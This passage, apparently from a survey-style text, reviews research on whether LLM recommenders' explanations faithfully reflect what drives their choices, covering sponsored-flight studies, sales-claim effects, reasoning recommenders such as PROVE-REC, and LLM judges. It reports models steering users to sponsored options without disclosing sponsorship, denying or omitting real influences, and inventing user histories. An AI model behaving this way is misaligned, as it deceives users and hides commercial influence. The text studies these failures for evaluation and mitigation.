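The procedure counts a factor as mentioned even if the response says it doesn't matter. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage, but in loan cases it called such details "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the details did influence the loan decision, that denial would mislead a reader more than silence. The procedure found 30 unmentioned influences in the other models. For Grok, it excluded ten of these because Grok mentioned them and 17 because it found no significant effect.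 Grok's explanations in those ten cases aren't necessarily faithful, so an auditor should count factors cited as reasons separately from those dismissed as irrelevant.

The same procedure could test a recommender. The auditor would record whether an item reaches the top ten, or how its ranking margin changes, instead of recording approval. Factors that might affect the ranking without being mentioned in the explanation include the seller's name and the spelling in the shopper's reviews.

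### Asking for a reason can change the choice

Asking a model to explain its decision can affect the decision. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Changes, Big Impact* with 18 models and 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 neutral résumés and made 40 variants of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with men or women.

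In one setting, the models chose between a variant and the neutral résumé. In the other, they scored each résumé from 1 to 100. The researchers ran both settings with and without a request for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict or score. They then averaged two measures of bias across the models:

| Setting and measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, gap between groups | 0.065 | 0.072 |
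| Direct choice, distance from ideal | 0.201 | 0.222 |
| Scoring, gap between groups | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| Scoring, distance from ideal | 0.702 | 0.759 |

The gap between groups is the difference in success rate between the most and least favoured groups, so 0.065 means 6.5 percentage points. The other measure is the distance between the results and those of an ideal judge who ignores the added details. In a direct choice, this judge would prefer the variant half the time, so a distance of 0.201 corresponds to a win rate about ten percentage points above or below 50%.

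All four averages rose when the models had to explain themselves, but bias fell in some models and rose in others. Explanations may have amplified the bias, but the evidence is weak because none of the researchers' four tests for a consistent direction was significant. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which written reasoning instead reduced bias in hiring. Tan and colleagues measured the influence of the added details and of the request for an explanation, but not whether the explanations mentioned the details.

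*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking models to explain their choices between risky options changed those choices. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of the conversational models closer to the choices of a perfectly rational decision-maker. Choices were often less rational when the models were asked for a full mathematical explanation than when they were asked for a short one. Claude Haiku 4.5 made less rational choices with either kind of explanation than with none.

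In an intervention test, an auditor should use the same request for an explanation as the shop's live system uses. If the shop generates an explanation only when a customer clicks "Why this item?", rerunning the whole prompt with a request for reasons may produce a different choice. The explanation would then describe a decision that the customer never saw.

### What models disclose about sponsorship

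A sponsor's payment is an influence that the operator knows about but the shopper may not. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. In April, Wu, Liu and colleagues published *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), which tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The operator's instructions, which users don't see, encouraged but did not require each model to favour sponsoring airlines. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

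In the first experiment, each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. They did so more often for users who seemed well off (64.1% on average) than for poorer ones (48.6%).

In the second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the model could suggest a sponsored alternative. When models did so, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and concealed the price in 21%. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a check against the flight records would have found no errors.

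The results for five of the models, averaged over the conditions in each experiment, were:

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not disclose sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of the five models, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned one. A model that makes good choices may therefore still not explain them openly. Cao and colleagues found something similar with groceries, where a model that produced better scores did not necessarily cite better features.

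The two columns come from separate experiments, so multiplying them would not give the share of recommendations with a hidden commercial reason. Finding that share would require an experiment that varies the sponsorship and checks whether the same replies disclose it.

A replication comes closer to this test. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also added short requests to the user's message. Averaged over the ten open-weight models, these had the following effects:

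| Addition to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

Asking the model to disregard the sponsorship instructions comes closest to removing the sponsorship. This request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 3.7%, which suggests that the instructions caused most of them. The study's title attributes the largest fall to the comparison table, but the request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well.

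The size of the commission affected recommendations much less than whether the user could afford the sponsored flight, which was more expensive. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A faithful explanation might therefore have to mention both the sponsorship and the model's assumption about what the user can afford.

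In the disclosure experiment, the open-weight models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 72% of the cases where they mentioned the sponsored flight, and the two OpenAI models in 69%. These figures depend heavily on which language model judges the replies. Across 1,000 replies, including those that didn't mention a sponsored flight, GPT-4o labelled 33% as concealing the sponsorship, while an open-weight judge labelled only 5% that way.

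Maier and colleagues also report that they at first underestimated concealment because they let the judge read the model's internal reasoning. That reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the operator's instructions, which the judge counted as disclosure, so the measured concealment rate was only 3%. Disclosure only helps users if it appears in the text they see, so the judge should read only that text. People should also label a sample, because language models disagree so much when judging concealment.

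### How much a sales claim is worth

Sellers can influence a model without paying the operator, by adding a sentence to the product description. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published in October 2026, measured how much such sentences are worth. They showed the models pairs of products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a sales claim to one of them. Then they raised the price of that product in steps until the model chose it only half the time:

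price-equivalent = smallest price increase at which the product's share of choices falls to 50% or less

Suppose the model chooses the product with the claim in 56% of trials when it costs 12% more, and in 20% when it costs 18% more. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at a 13% price increase, so the claim is worth about 13% of the price. To cancel out any preference for the first option, the researchers varied which product came first and which carried the claim.

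They ran 113,472 trials in all. For headphones, GPT-4o's results included:

| Sentence added | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Recommended by audio experts | At least 95% | 19.8% |
| Top-selling model, over 100,000 customers | At least 95% | 21.4% |

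The price difference that these sentences could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $130 headphones, the claim about 10,000 customers could offset about $17, while the claim about low stock could offset only about $2. These differences are hard to see at equal prices, because GPT-4o then nearly always chose the product with the added sentence.

As in the earlier comparison of two headsets, what decides the choice depends on the competing product. Even a neutral sentence can decide between otherwise identical headphones. If the competitor costs 10% less, that sentence will rarely change the result, but the claim about 10,000 customers often will.

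The values also varied between models. The experts' recommendation was worth 19.8% for GPT-4o but 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Part of this difference may come from how strongly price affects each model's choices. If price has little effect, even a claim that affects the choices only slightly will offset a large price increase.

The models could answer only "Left" or "Right", so the study measured what influenced their choices but not what their explanations would have mentioned. A model might have cited the sales figures every time. An auditor could also ask the models for reasons and check how often they cite the claim, but would have to measure the price-equivalents again because asking for reasons might change the choices.

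### A poor reason, openly stated

A model can also openly state a reason that its user would reject. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reported an example in which DeepSeek-R1 had to choose a stainless steel pan for deep frying. It first picked a pan with a higher temperature limit and three-layer construction, which spreads heat evenly. After the researchers added labels such as "Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" to another pan, DeepSeek-R1 switched to that one and gave as one of its reasons that the product was "Highlighted as a Best Seller/Amazon's Choice".

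This example includes both measurements, since the labels were the only change in the input and the explanation cites them. The labels were invented and gave no information about how well the pan fries, so they were a poor reason to switch. But because the explanation discloses that they played a part, the shopper can ignore them and compare the pans' construction. A smoother explanation that mentioned only the steel and the pan's suitability for frying would have hidden the labels' influence.

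The model may have switched by chance in this one pair of responses, but given the wider results, the labels probably influenced it. On 200 shopping tasks, adding popularity claims to a worse product lowered DeepSeek-R1's rate of correct choices from 89.5% to 71.0%. The rates for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro fell by 19.5 to 24.5 percentage points. These results don't show how often the models cited the claims.

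Warning GPT-4o about popular opinion, brand names and similar distractions reduced its loss from 19.5 to 8.5 points. Such a warning affects what the model chooses. Training the model to leave best-seller labels out of its explanations would make the explanations look better, but the labels could still determine which product it recommends.

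## Making the recommendation depend on the stated reasons

When an explanation doesn't match the decision, a developer can either correct the explanation, for instance by writing it from attributions, or change the system so that the decision depends on the stated reasons.

Recommenders that write out their reasoning before choosing an item seem well suited to making the choice depend on that reasoning, but they can still base the choice on the user history alone.

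### Rationales written in hindsight

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec-Think*, trained a language model to write a few sentences about a user's interests and then generate the code that identifies a short video. Training required examples of good reasoning, but nobody had recorded why users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou watched particular videos, so the researchers generated the reasons afterwards. They took the video a user watched next (the target), found the most similar items in the user's history, and prompted the model to explain why someone with those items in their history would choose the target. They then trained the model to produce this rationale, followed by the target, from the full history.

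Suppose a shopper has bought three audio products, a kettle and a desk lamp, and then buys the over-ear headset. The search finds the audio products, so the rationale is about audio. If the shopper had bought a toaster instead, the search would have found the kettle, and the rationale would have been about kitchen equipment. The history is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from knowing the next purchase.

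Rationales made this way are easy to produce and relevant, but they teach the model to present a purchase as the natural result of the user's history, even when it was a gift or an impulse. They also contain no information about what influenced a recommender. In live use, the next purchase isn't available to the model. It may generate a rationale that would fit many items, or one that suits an item it already favours. In the second case, the rationale would be a justification even though it comes before the recommendation.

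The next training stage rewards the model for its recommendations. The model writes its reasoning and generates several candidate items, and the reward is the number of tokens that the best candidate's code shares with the target's:

reward = max over candidates of Σ [candidate's token = target's token]

If the target's code is (12, 7, 45) and the closest candidate is (12, 7, 30), the reward is 2. A paragraph about comfort and one about colour receive the same reward if the same candidates follow them.

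On Amazon beauty products, adding the reasoning stages raised the share of cases with the right item in the top ten from 7.35% to 7.91%. In a one-week test on 1.29% of Kuaishou's traffic, OneRec-Think increased the time users spent in the app by 0.159%. Neither result shows that the reasoning text itself helped, because the version with it also had more training.

Liu and colleagues argue that the reasoning guides the choice rather than justifying it afterward. As evidence, they generated recommendations at several points in the reasoning and found that the videos matched the text written up to that point. This is a real intervention because the history stayed the same while the text grew. However, it covers only selected examples, and naming a topic might have had the same effect as giving a reason.

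In the deployed system, the text can explain even less of the choice. Reasoning is too slow for live use, so the full model prepares the reasoning and the first two tokens of a video's three-token code in advance. A faster model then uses current data to choose the last token from 8,192 possibilities. The stored reasoning may explain why the user received a certain kind of video, but not why they received that particular one.

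### Does the reasoning help the prediction?

The team behind OneRec-Think later reported in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) that reasoning first had brought no significant advantage over choosing directly. For their next system, they measured how the reasoning changed the probability of the item the user really chose next:

gain = log p(next item | history, reasoning) − log p(next item | history)

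After the team fine-tuned the model on written rationales, the average gain was negative for videos, products, advertisements and live streams, meaning that the reasoning made the right item less likely. The team then had the model attempt each example several times and trained it on the attempts that ended in the right item. The average gain was then positive in all four areas.

Even before the extra training, adding more of the reasoning text generally raised the right item's probability above its level in reasoning mode before any text was written. The team takes this as a sign that the text wasn't merely post hoc. But the model did better still when it skipped reasoning mode altogether, so the text evidently recovered only part of what was lost by switching to that mode.

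Reasoning that improves the prediction can be less accurate about the user. For product recommendations, the share of cited items that were in the user's history fell from 97.9% to 83.3% after the extra training, although it rose for videos and advertisements.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation*, measured the gain for each sentence. Their system, GainReason, first calculates the average log-probability of the L tokens in the next item's code, given the history and the first j sentences:

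ℓ_j = (1/L) Σ log p(token | history, sentences 1 to j, earlier tokens of the code)

gain of sentence j = ℓ_j − ℓ_(j−1)

For the headset, the result might look like this:

| Sentence added | ℓ | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, history only | −2.0 | |
| This shopper values comfort | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| The microphone matters most | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| A longer battery life would help | −1.2 | +0.6 |

The total gain is 0.8 per token. For a code with three tokens, the headset becomes e^2.4, or about 11, times more likely.

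GainReason trains the model to write more sentences with above-average gains. It also trains the recommender to make better use of the text, focusing on cases where the reasoning had made almost no difference. The sentence-level measurements added 1.31 seconds, or about 1%, to each training step compared with OneRec-Think.

Li and colleagues then compared each system with its reasoning turned on and off. The share of cases with the right item in the top five included these results:

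| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Films, Evo-Rec | 5.28% | 5.26% |
| Films, GainReason | 5.25% | 5.41% |
| Yelp, OneRec-Think | 2.99% | 3.02% |
| Yelp, GainReason | 3.03% | 3.20% |

Evo-Rec is a system whose training rewards it for ranking the right item highly. Without reasoning, GainReason and Evo-Rec performed almost equally well, so GainReason's lead in these comparisons came mostly from the reasoning it generated. Across several accuracy measures, reasoning improved GainReason's results by an average of 2.3% on films, 5.8% on industrial products and 7.4% on Yelp.

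In one example, both systems correctly noticed a user's interest in Disney and family animation. OneRec-Think also misidentified past items and treated the target as something already in the history, and these mistakes had negative gains. Some sentences that described the history correctly didn't have positive gains either. Li and colleagues suggest that the recommender sometimes fails to use good information in its own text.

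GainReason also starts with rationales written in hindsight. Another language model wrote them with the next item in its prompt and instructions not to mention the item or make it look inevitable. These instructions should prevent the most obvious leaks, but the item can still affect which interests a rationale describes.

Predictive gain also differs from influence on the recommendation. If the sentence about the microphone moves a conference headset into first place, but the shopper later buys a different headset, the sentence strongly influences what the shopper sees and has a negative gain for the headset bought. To check an explanation, the developer would have to measure each sentence's effect on the recommended item.

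### Choosing from claims and cited reviews

PROVE-REC, which Hou and colleagues presented in October 2026, restricts the information available when the recommender makes its choice. The same language model runs twice. In the first run, it receives up to 20 past interactions, with ratings and shortened reviews for the three most recent, and writes a list of claims. For the shopper with three audio products, the list would be:

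- prefer comfort, citing the headphone review
- avoid short battery life, citing the earbud review

In the second run, the model receives only these claims and the two cited reviews, so it doesn't see the review that praises the microphone. It chooses from the whole catalogue. Hou and colleagues call the list a "preference proof", although it isn't a proof in the logical sense.

The first run's training examples come from the history alone, so they avoid the hindsight in OneRec-Think's rationales. At least 96% of the examples pass an automatic filter, which checks that each claim has the right format and cites a real earlier entry. The filter doesn't check whether the claim follows from the cited review.

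Even with the second run restricted, the model could attach a claim to any review, or ignore the claims and base its recommendation on the reviews alone. PROVE-REC therefore trains the model on two contrasts.

The grounding contrast measures whether the comfort claim depends on the headphone review. The system hides that review and calculates how likely the model is to write the claim. It then does the same with a control, the microphone review:

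grounding contrast = log p(claim | control hidden) − log p(claim | cited review hidden)

Both terms are averages per token. If they are −0.50 and −0.58, the contrast is 0.08, so hiding the headphone review lowers the claim's score more than hiding the control review does. The control is needed because hiding any review may affect the model slightly.

The system's control is the nearest uncited entry with a similar rating. This works well for comfort, since the headphone and microphone reviews both gave five stars. But the earbud review is the only negative one, so the system has to use the microphone review for the battery claim too. A positive contrast might then show only that the model's "avoid" depends on some complaint being present, not specifically on the one about batteries.

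The influence contrast measures whether the claim affects the ranking. The system deletes the claim but leaves the other claim and both cited reviews in place:

influence contrast = M(all claims, cited reviews) − M(claims without this one, cited reviews)

Here M is the ranking margin between the item the shopper bought next and a sample of competitors. If M is 0.50 with both claims and 0.30 without the comfort claim, the contrast is 0.20.

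Each contrast enters the training through a penalty:

penalty = log(1 + exp(−contrast / τ))

The parameter τ sets how sharply the penalty changes with the contrast. With τ = 1, the penalty is 2.13 for a contrast of −2, 0.69 for a contrast of 0 and 0.13 for a contrast of 2.

### Preserving the ranking

Leaving out most of the history could make the recommendations worse. To limit the damage, PROVE-REC also scores a set of items with the full history and converts the scores into probabilities, q_full. It does the same with only the claims and cited reviews to get q_claims, and penalises the difference:

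preservation loss = Σ q_full(i) × log [q_full(i) / q_claims(i)]

Suppose three headsets have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 given the full history, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given the claims and cited reviews. The loss is 0.04. Hou and colleagues prove that the top K items stay the same if the gap between the probabilities in places K and K + 1 is greater than √(2 × loss), which is 0.28 here. The gap between first and second place is 0.3, so the top headset is guaranteed to stay the same. The gap between second and third place is 0.2, which is too small to guarantee the top two, although the order didn't change in this example. The result applies only to the items in the comparison set.

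The complete training objective is:

loss = task loss + λ × (grounding penalty + influence penalty) / 2 + μ × preservation loss

The task loss covers writing the claims, generating the right item's code and ranking that item above the others. The weights λ and μ control how much the remaining terms count.

### What PROVE-REC achieved

Hou and colleagues tested the system on Amazon groceries, Amazon tools and Yelp businesses. A test succeeds when its contrast is above zero:

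| | Grocery | Tools | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding, claims without verification | 51.9% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| Grounding, PROVE-REC | 76.8% | 73.9% | 67.4% |
| Influence, claims without verification | 53.2% | 52.7% | 51.8% |
| Influence, PROVE-REC | 82.1% | 80.3% | 72.6% |

Without the verification objectives, both tests succeeded about half the time, as expected if the signs of the contrasts were random. The claims looked just as organised and cited real entries, but hiding the cited entry had barely more effect than hiding the control. On groceries, deleting a claim reduced the margin by 0.018 on average, while changing the claims' format moved it by 0.041. In the full system, deleting a claim reduced the margin by 0.244 and reformatting moved it by 0.019.

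The success rates don't measure how strongly a claim depends on its cited evidence. On groceries, hiding that evidence lowered the average log-probability of the claim's tokens by 0.061, compared with 0.012 for the control. The typical probability of a token fell by about 6% and 1%, respectively, so the model often remained quite likely to write the claim without its evidence.

The extra requirements didn't reduce accuracy. The share of users with the right item in the top ten was:

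| | Grocery | Tools | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, choosing directly | 6.08% | 3.21% | 3.66% |
| Best rival system | 6.42% | 3.55% | 3.97% |
| PROVE-REC | 6.59% | 3.71% | 4.08% |

On every accuracy measure, PROVE-REC beat the best competing method by 2.0% to 7.5%. By contrast, on groceries and Yelp, unrestricted written reasoning did slightly worse than using the reviews directly, though it did slightly better on tools.

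Running both passes took about 313 milliseconds per recommendation, compared with about 65 for choosing directly. The claims only need updating when the shopper's history changes, so a shop can store them and run only the second pass when the shopper visits. The second pass alone took about 63 milliseconds.

### What its tests miss

PROVE-REC's training optimises the same contrasts that its evaluation measures. High scores show that the training worked, but a different test, such as changing "prefer comfort" to "avoid comfort", would be better evidence of faithfulness. Hou and colleagues use this reversal to introduce the problem, but their experiments delete the claim instead. A model could pass the deletion test even if its recommendation doesn't depend on whether the claim is to prefer or avoid comfort, because the word "comfort" alone might make it favour comfortable headsets.

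The influence test also tracks the item the shopper bought next rather than the one the system recommended. For groceries, the item bought next ranked outside the top ten for more than 93% of users, so most of the measurements probably concern a product the shopper wouldn't have seen near the top of the list. A shop that wants to explain its recommendations should repeat the test with the recommended item and its strongest competitor.

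Another limit is that the cited review stays in the prompt when the system deletes a claim. Suppose the recommended headset's margin behaves like this:

| Second run receives | Margin |
|---|---|
| Comfort claim and headphone review | 0.50 |
| Headphone review only | 0.45 |
| Comfort claim only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

The explanation passes the test, which compares the top two rows, because the margin falls by 0.05 without the claim. But removing the review would lower the margin by 0.30. The review shows that the shopper bought headphones, and this alone might account for most of the headset's lead. The explanation "We chose this because you value comfort" would then give a minor reason and omit the main one. Testing all four combinations would reveal the review's larger effect.

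The opposite error can also occur when the claim only repeats what the review states. Deleting the claim may then change nothing, even though comfort mattered. PROVE-REC counts this as a failure and trains the model to rely on the claim as well.

Hou and colleagues don't report how often both links hold for the same claim. If failures at the two links were independent, both would hold about 63% of the time on groceries and 49% on Yelp. They prove an upper limit on the failure rate at each link, but the limit for grounding on groceries is 96.8%, far above the measured 23.2%. The definition of the penalty also guarantees that the measured rate never exceeds the limit calculated from the same cases, so staying below it is no extra evidence for the system.

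The biggest limitation for explanations with several perspectives is that the training examples contain few claims. They average 1.19 claims on groceries, 1.15 on tools and exactly 1.00 on Yelp, although they cite between 2.4 and 2.7 past entries on average. The headset example, with one preference and one dislike, already has more claims than most of them. Hou and colleagues also show a recommendation of instant miso soup with three claims, about Asian soups, easy preparation and healthy food. A developer who wants explanations like this would need training examples with more claims and would have to test claims in combination, because two claims may support the same item.

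### Rewarding accurate disclosure

PROVE-REC needs a recommender built for the purpose. A more general method leaves the decision process alone and trains the model to explain it better. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a reward that depends on whether a factor changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
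|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Did not change the answer | 0 | 1 |

For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, with "to be helpful" and "to take credit" as the options. The researchers insert "secretly" before "stayed". The model's explanation then earns the reward only by mentioning the word if the model switches from the first option to the second, or by leaving it out if the answer stays the same.

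They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, using either random words like this or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The correlation between influence and mention (Phi-CCT) started near zero and rose to:

| Change to the question | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hint | 0.664 | 0.607 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was less useful. It taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word or hint had changed their answer, but their explanations still often denied or omitted the influence. The paper gives the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, twice for detecting hints after this fine-tuning, so one pair may be a copying error.

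Disclosure improved on new question datasets too, but mostly for the kind of change used in training. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints. Training on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen3 showed no comparable transfer. A shop that trains its model to disclose best-seller labels therefore can't assume the model will also disclose sponsorship.

The training data also contain equal numbers of influential and uninfluential changes. In a real shop, far fewer factors influence a recommendation, so the same mention rates would give a lower Phi-CCT and a larger share of false reasons.

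The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model judged that the inserted factor had no influence. Short explanations contain fewer false reasons, but they may leave out context that readers need.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a separate set of tests for each model, since a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's. The researchers generated 16 explanations per prompt during training and limited the models to 8 billion parameters so that each would fit on a single GPU. They identified the influential factors before training and didn't update the results. If training changes the model's decisions, the model may learn to accurately explain decisions it no longer makes. The researchers acknowledge this risk but didn't measure how much the decisions had changed.

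### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, keep the model as it is and change its input. Their method works like this:

1. A helper model lists the separate facts in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains its answer.
3. The helper finds the facts that the explanation doesn't credit and removes them from the question.
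4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives this answer with its new explanation.

Suppose a shopper asks for headphones and mentions sore ears, a long commute and a well-paid job. The model recommends an expensive headset and gives comfort and battery life as its reasons. The method then removes the job, which the explanation left out, from the request and runs the model again. If the job had influenced the first choice, the model may now pick a cheaper headset, and the shopper is shown that one instead.

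Luo and colleagues tested the method on factual questions with a hint about the answer. They measured the correlation between each fact's effect and how often the explanations credited it, as in the work of Matton and colleagues:

| | No treatment | Instruction to ignore the hint | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |

These tests favour the method because they use only questions where the hint had already changed the answer (100 for Qwen and 86 for Gemma), and because a hint is easy to delete without damaging the question.

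The explanations also became more useful for predicting the model's other answers. Without treatment, they misled the observer, giving negative normalised gains. Removal raised the gain from −8% to 21% for Qwen and from −19% to 13% for Gemma.

On 100 questions about social bias, where the facts are harder to separate, the improvement was less consistent:

| | No treatment | Removal | Removal with sub-questions |
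|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

In the last column, the main model also splits each question into parts and answers them in separate conversations. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the differences could be due to chance. For the larger Qwen model, removing the facts that the first explanation didn't credit reduced the number of influential facts that the explanations hardly mentioned from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce the number for the smaller model, which credited different facts each time it answered the same question. Its second explanation could therefore leave out a fact that had been kept because the first one credited it.

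The method does not remove false reasons. If an explanation cites the sore ears when they had no effect on the choice, they stay in the question, and the next explanation may cite them again. The deletion can also be incomplete. For example, the expensive brands in the user history might still reveal the shopper's pay.

The method works without access to the model's weights, but each answer requires two runs of the main model plus several of the helper. This makes it too slow for most live recommendations, although it might suit a shopping assistant whose users will wait a few seconds.

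The method could also make recommendations worse. If an explanation cites three of 20 past purchases, the method deletes the other 17, which may contain most of the useful information about the shopper. PROVE-REC restricts its input similarly, but its training prepares the model for this and includes the preservation loss. Luo and colleagues measured changes in the faithfulness of the explanations but not in the quality of the answers.

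If the recommended item changes after the deletion, the system can either show the new item or keep the original and add the missing reason to the explanation. The second option requires testing which of the deleted facts mattered. Keeping the original would make sense if the explanation had left out a complaint about battery life, but showing the new item would probably be better if it had left out the shopper's salary.

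## Judging explanations with users and language models

An intervention test can show that an explanation is faithful, but not that it helps anyone. Developers usually test helpfulness with a rating study, in which people or a language model (an LLM judge) read and score explanations. The results depend heavily on the questions asked, the choice of raters and what the raters can see.

### What a rating study has to settle

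*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists seven aims for explanations that Tintarev and Masthoff set out earlier. An explanation can show how the system works (transparency), let users tell the system it is wrong (scrutability) or raise their confidence in it (trust). It can also help them pursue their own goals (effectiveness), save them effort (efficiency), change their minds (persuasiveness) or please them (satisfaction). These aims can conflict. For example, a shop that explained that it ranks products with high profit margins higher would be more transparent but probably less trusted.

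The choice of raters also matters, because only the person who received a recommendation knows whether the film suits them. Ratings by other people are guesses, and so are ratings by LLM judges, although these judges are cheap enough to score thousands of texts.

Most studies collect only opinions, but Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) also measured choices in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*. They asked people about their tastes, then varied the mix of good and bad points in the explanations to measure how much slanted explanations led people to choose less suitable recommendations. An explanation that led people to a less suitable choice could still score well for persuasiveness.

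### Eighteen prompts, fourteen judges

Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues published the largest test of LLMs as judges of recommendation explanations in September 2026, in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*. Their recommender finds films by following links in a knowledge graph. One path runs from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre "drama film", and finally to the recommended film, *Dark Water*. The path records how the recommender reached the film, so a truthful explanation is available.

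The researchers took 989 recommendations for 100 users and had the language model gpt-oss 120b explain each one in 18 ways. The prompts varied in their description of the reader's expertise, whether they included up to 20 films from the user's history, whether they included the path, and whether they named transparency as the goal.

When both the history and the path were deliberately left out of the prompt, gpt-oss often made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. When the prompt included both, the model used the path and ignored the rest of the history, so supplying both did not produce an explanation with two perspectives.

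Fourteen language models then scored every text from 1 to 5 on six criteria:

| Criterion | What the rater judged |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Whether the text makes the system more transparent |
| Understanding | Whether it helps the reader see why this film appeared |
| Satisfaction | Whether the reader is satisfied with it |
| Persuasiveness | Whether it makes the reader want to watch the film |
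| Scrutability | Whether it would help the reader notice wrong recommendations |
| Recommendation quality | Whether the film is good and fits the reader's taste |

The judges received three films from the user's history, the recommended film and the explanation. In a parallel study, 216 people used the same criteria to rate explanations written for other users. They covered only five of the 18 versions, with 20 texts from each, and every participant read eight texts. The average scores across all six criteria were:

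| What the prompt added to the film's title | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, transparency goal | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, history, transparency goal | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| History | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Neither the users nor the language models marked down the explanations that could not be truthful. Users gave the highest average rating to the version whose writer knew nothing about the user's tastes or the recommender's method. Both groups ranked the path version last, although it was the only one of the five whose writer had any information about how the recommender chose the film.

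Length explains some of this. The path texts averaged about 28 words, while the longest of the 18 versions averaged about 150, and both groups tended to score longer texts higher. The people in the study never saw a long explanation based on the path, so they may have disliked the brevity more than the content. Brevity can't fully explain the LLM judges' scores, because prompts that added the history and a description of the method to the path raised those scores by only 0.25 on average.

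The raters also had little chance of catching a false statement. If an explanation mentioned a fourth film that the user had supposedly enjoyed, the rater had no information to rule it out. Wardatzky and colleagues think people might notice such errors more easily in explanations of recommendations made to them.

The transparency scores are the most worrying, because asking a model to sound transparent was evidently enough to raise them. People rated texts as more transparent when the prompt named transparency as the goal, although neither of the two versions they saw with this goal had any information about the method.

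The explanations also affected how the judges rated the films. DeepSeek's average score for recommendation quality ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across the 18 versions, although the films were the same.

### How far people and judges agreed

Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement on the scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Alpha was between 0.04 and 0.11 among people, depending on the version, 0.21 among large open-weight models, and 0.03 among small ones.

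The LLM judges agreed much more closely on how to rank the texts. Some models were stricter than others but ordered the texts similarly, so Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, averaged 0.66 between pairs of judges. Between pairs of people, it averaged only 0.08 to 0.24.

Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the human results, with an alpha of 0.45 and a tau of 0.41. Larger models generally did better, and the researchers recommend using judges with at least 120 billion parameters. They also recommend testing each criterion first, because people and models scored scrutability very differently. People gave it their highest average score, 3.78, and their scores for it were closely related to their other scores, which suggests that readers who liked a text assumed it would also help them spot mistakes. The models gave scrutability an average score below 3, with little relation to their scores on other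 criteria.

Some judges were also inconsistent. With a little randomness switched on, eight of the 14 gave identical scores in fewer than half of their repeated runs.

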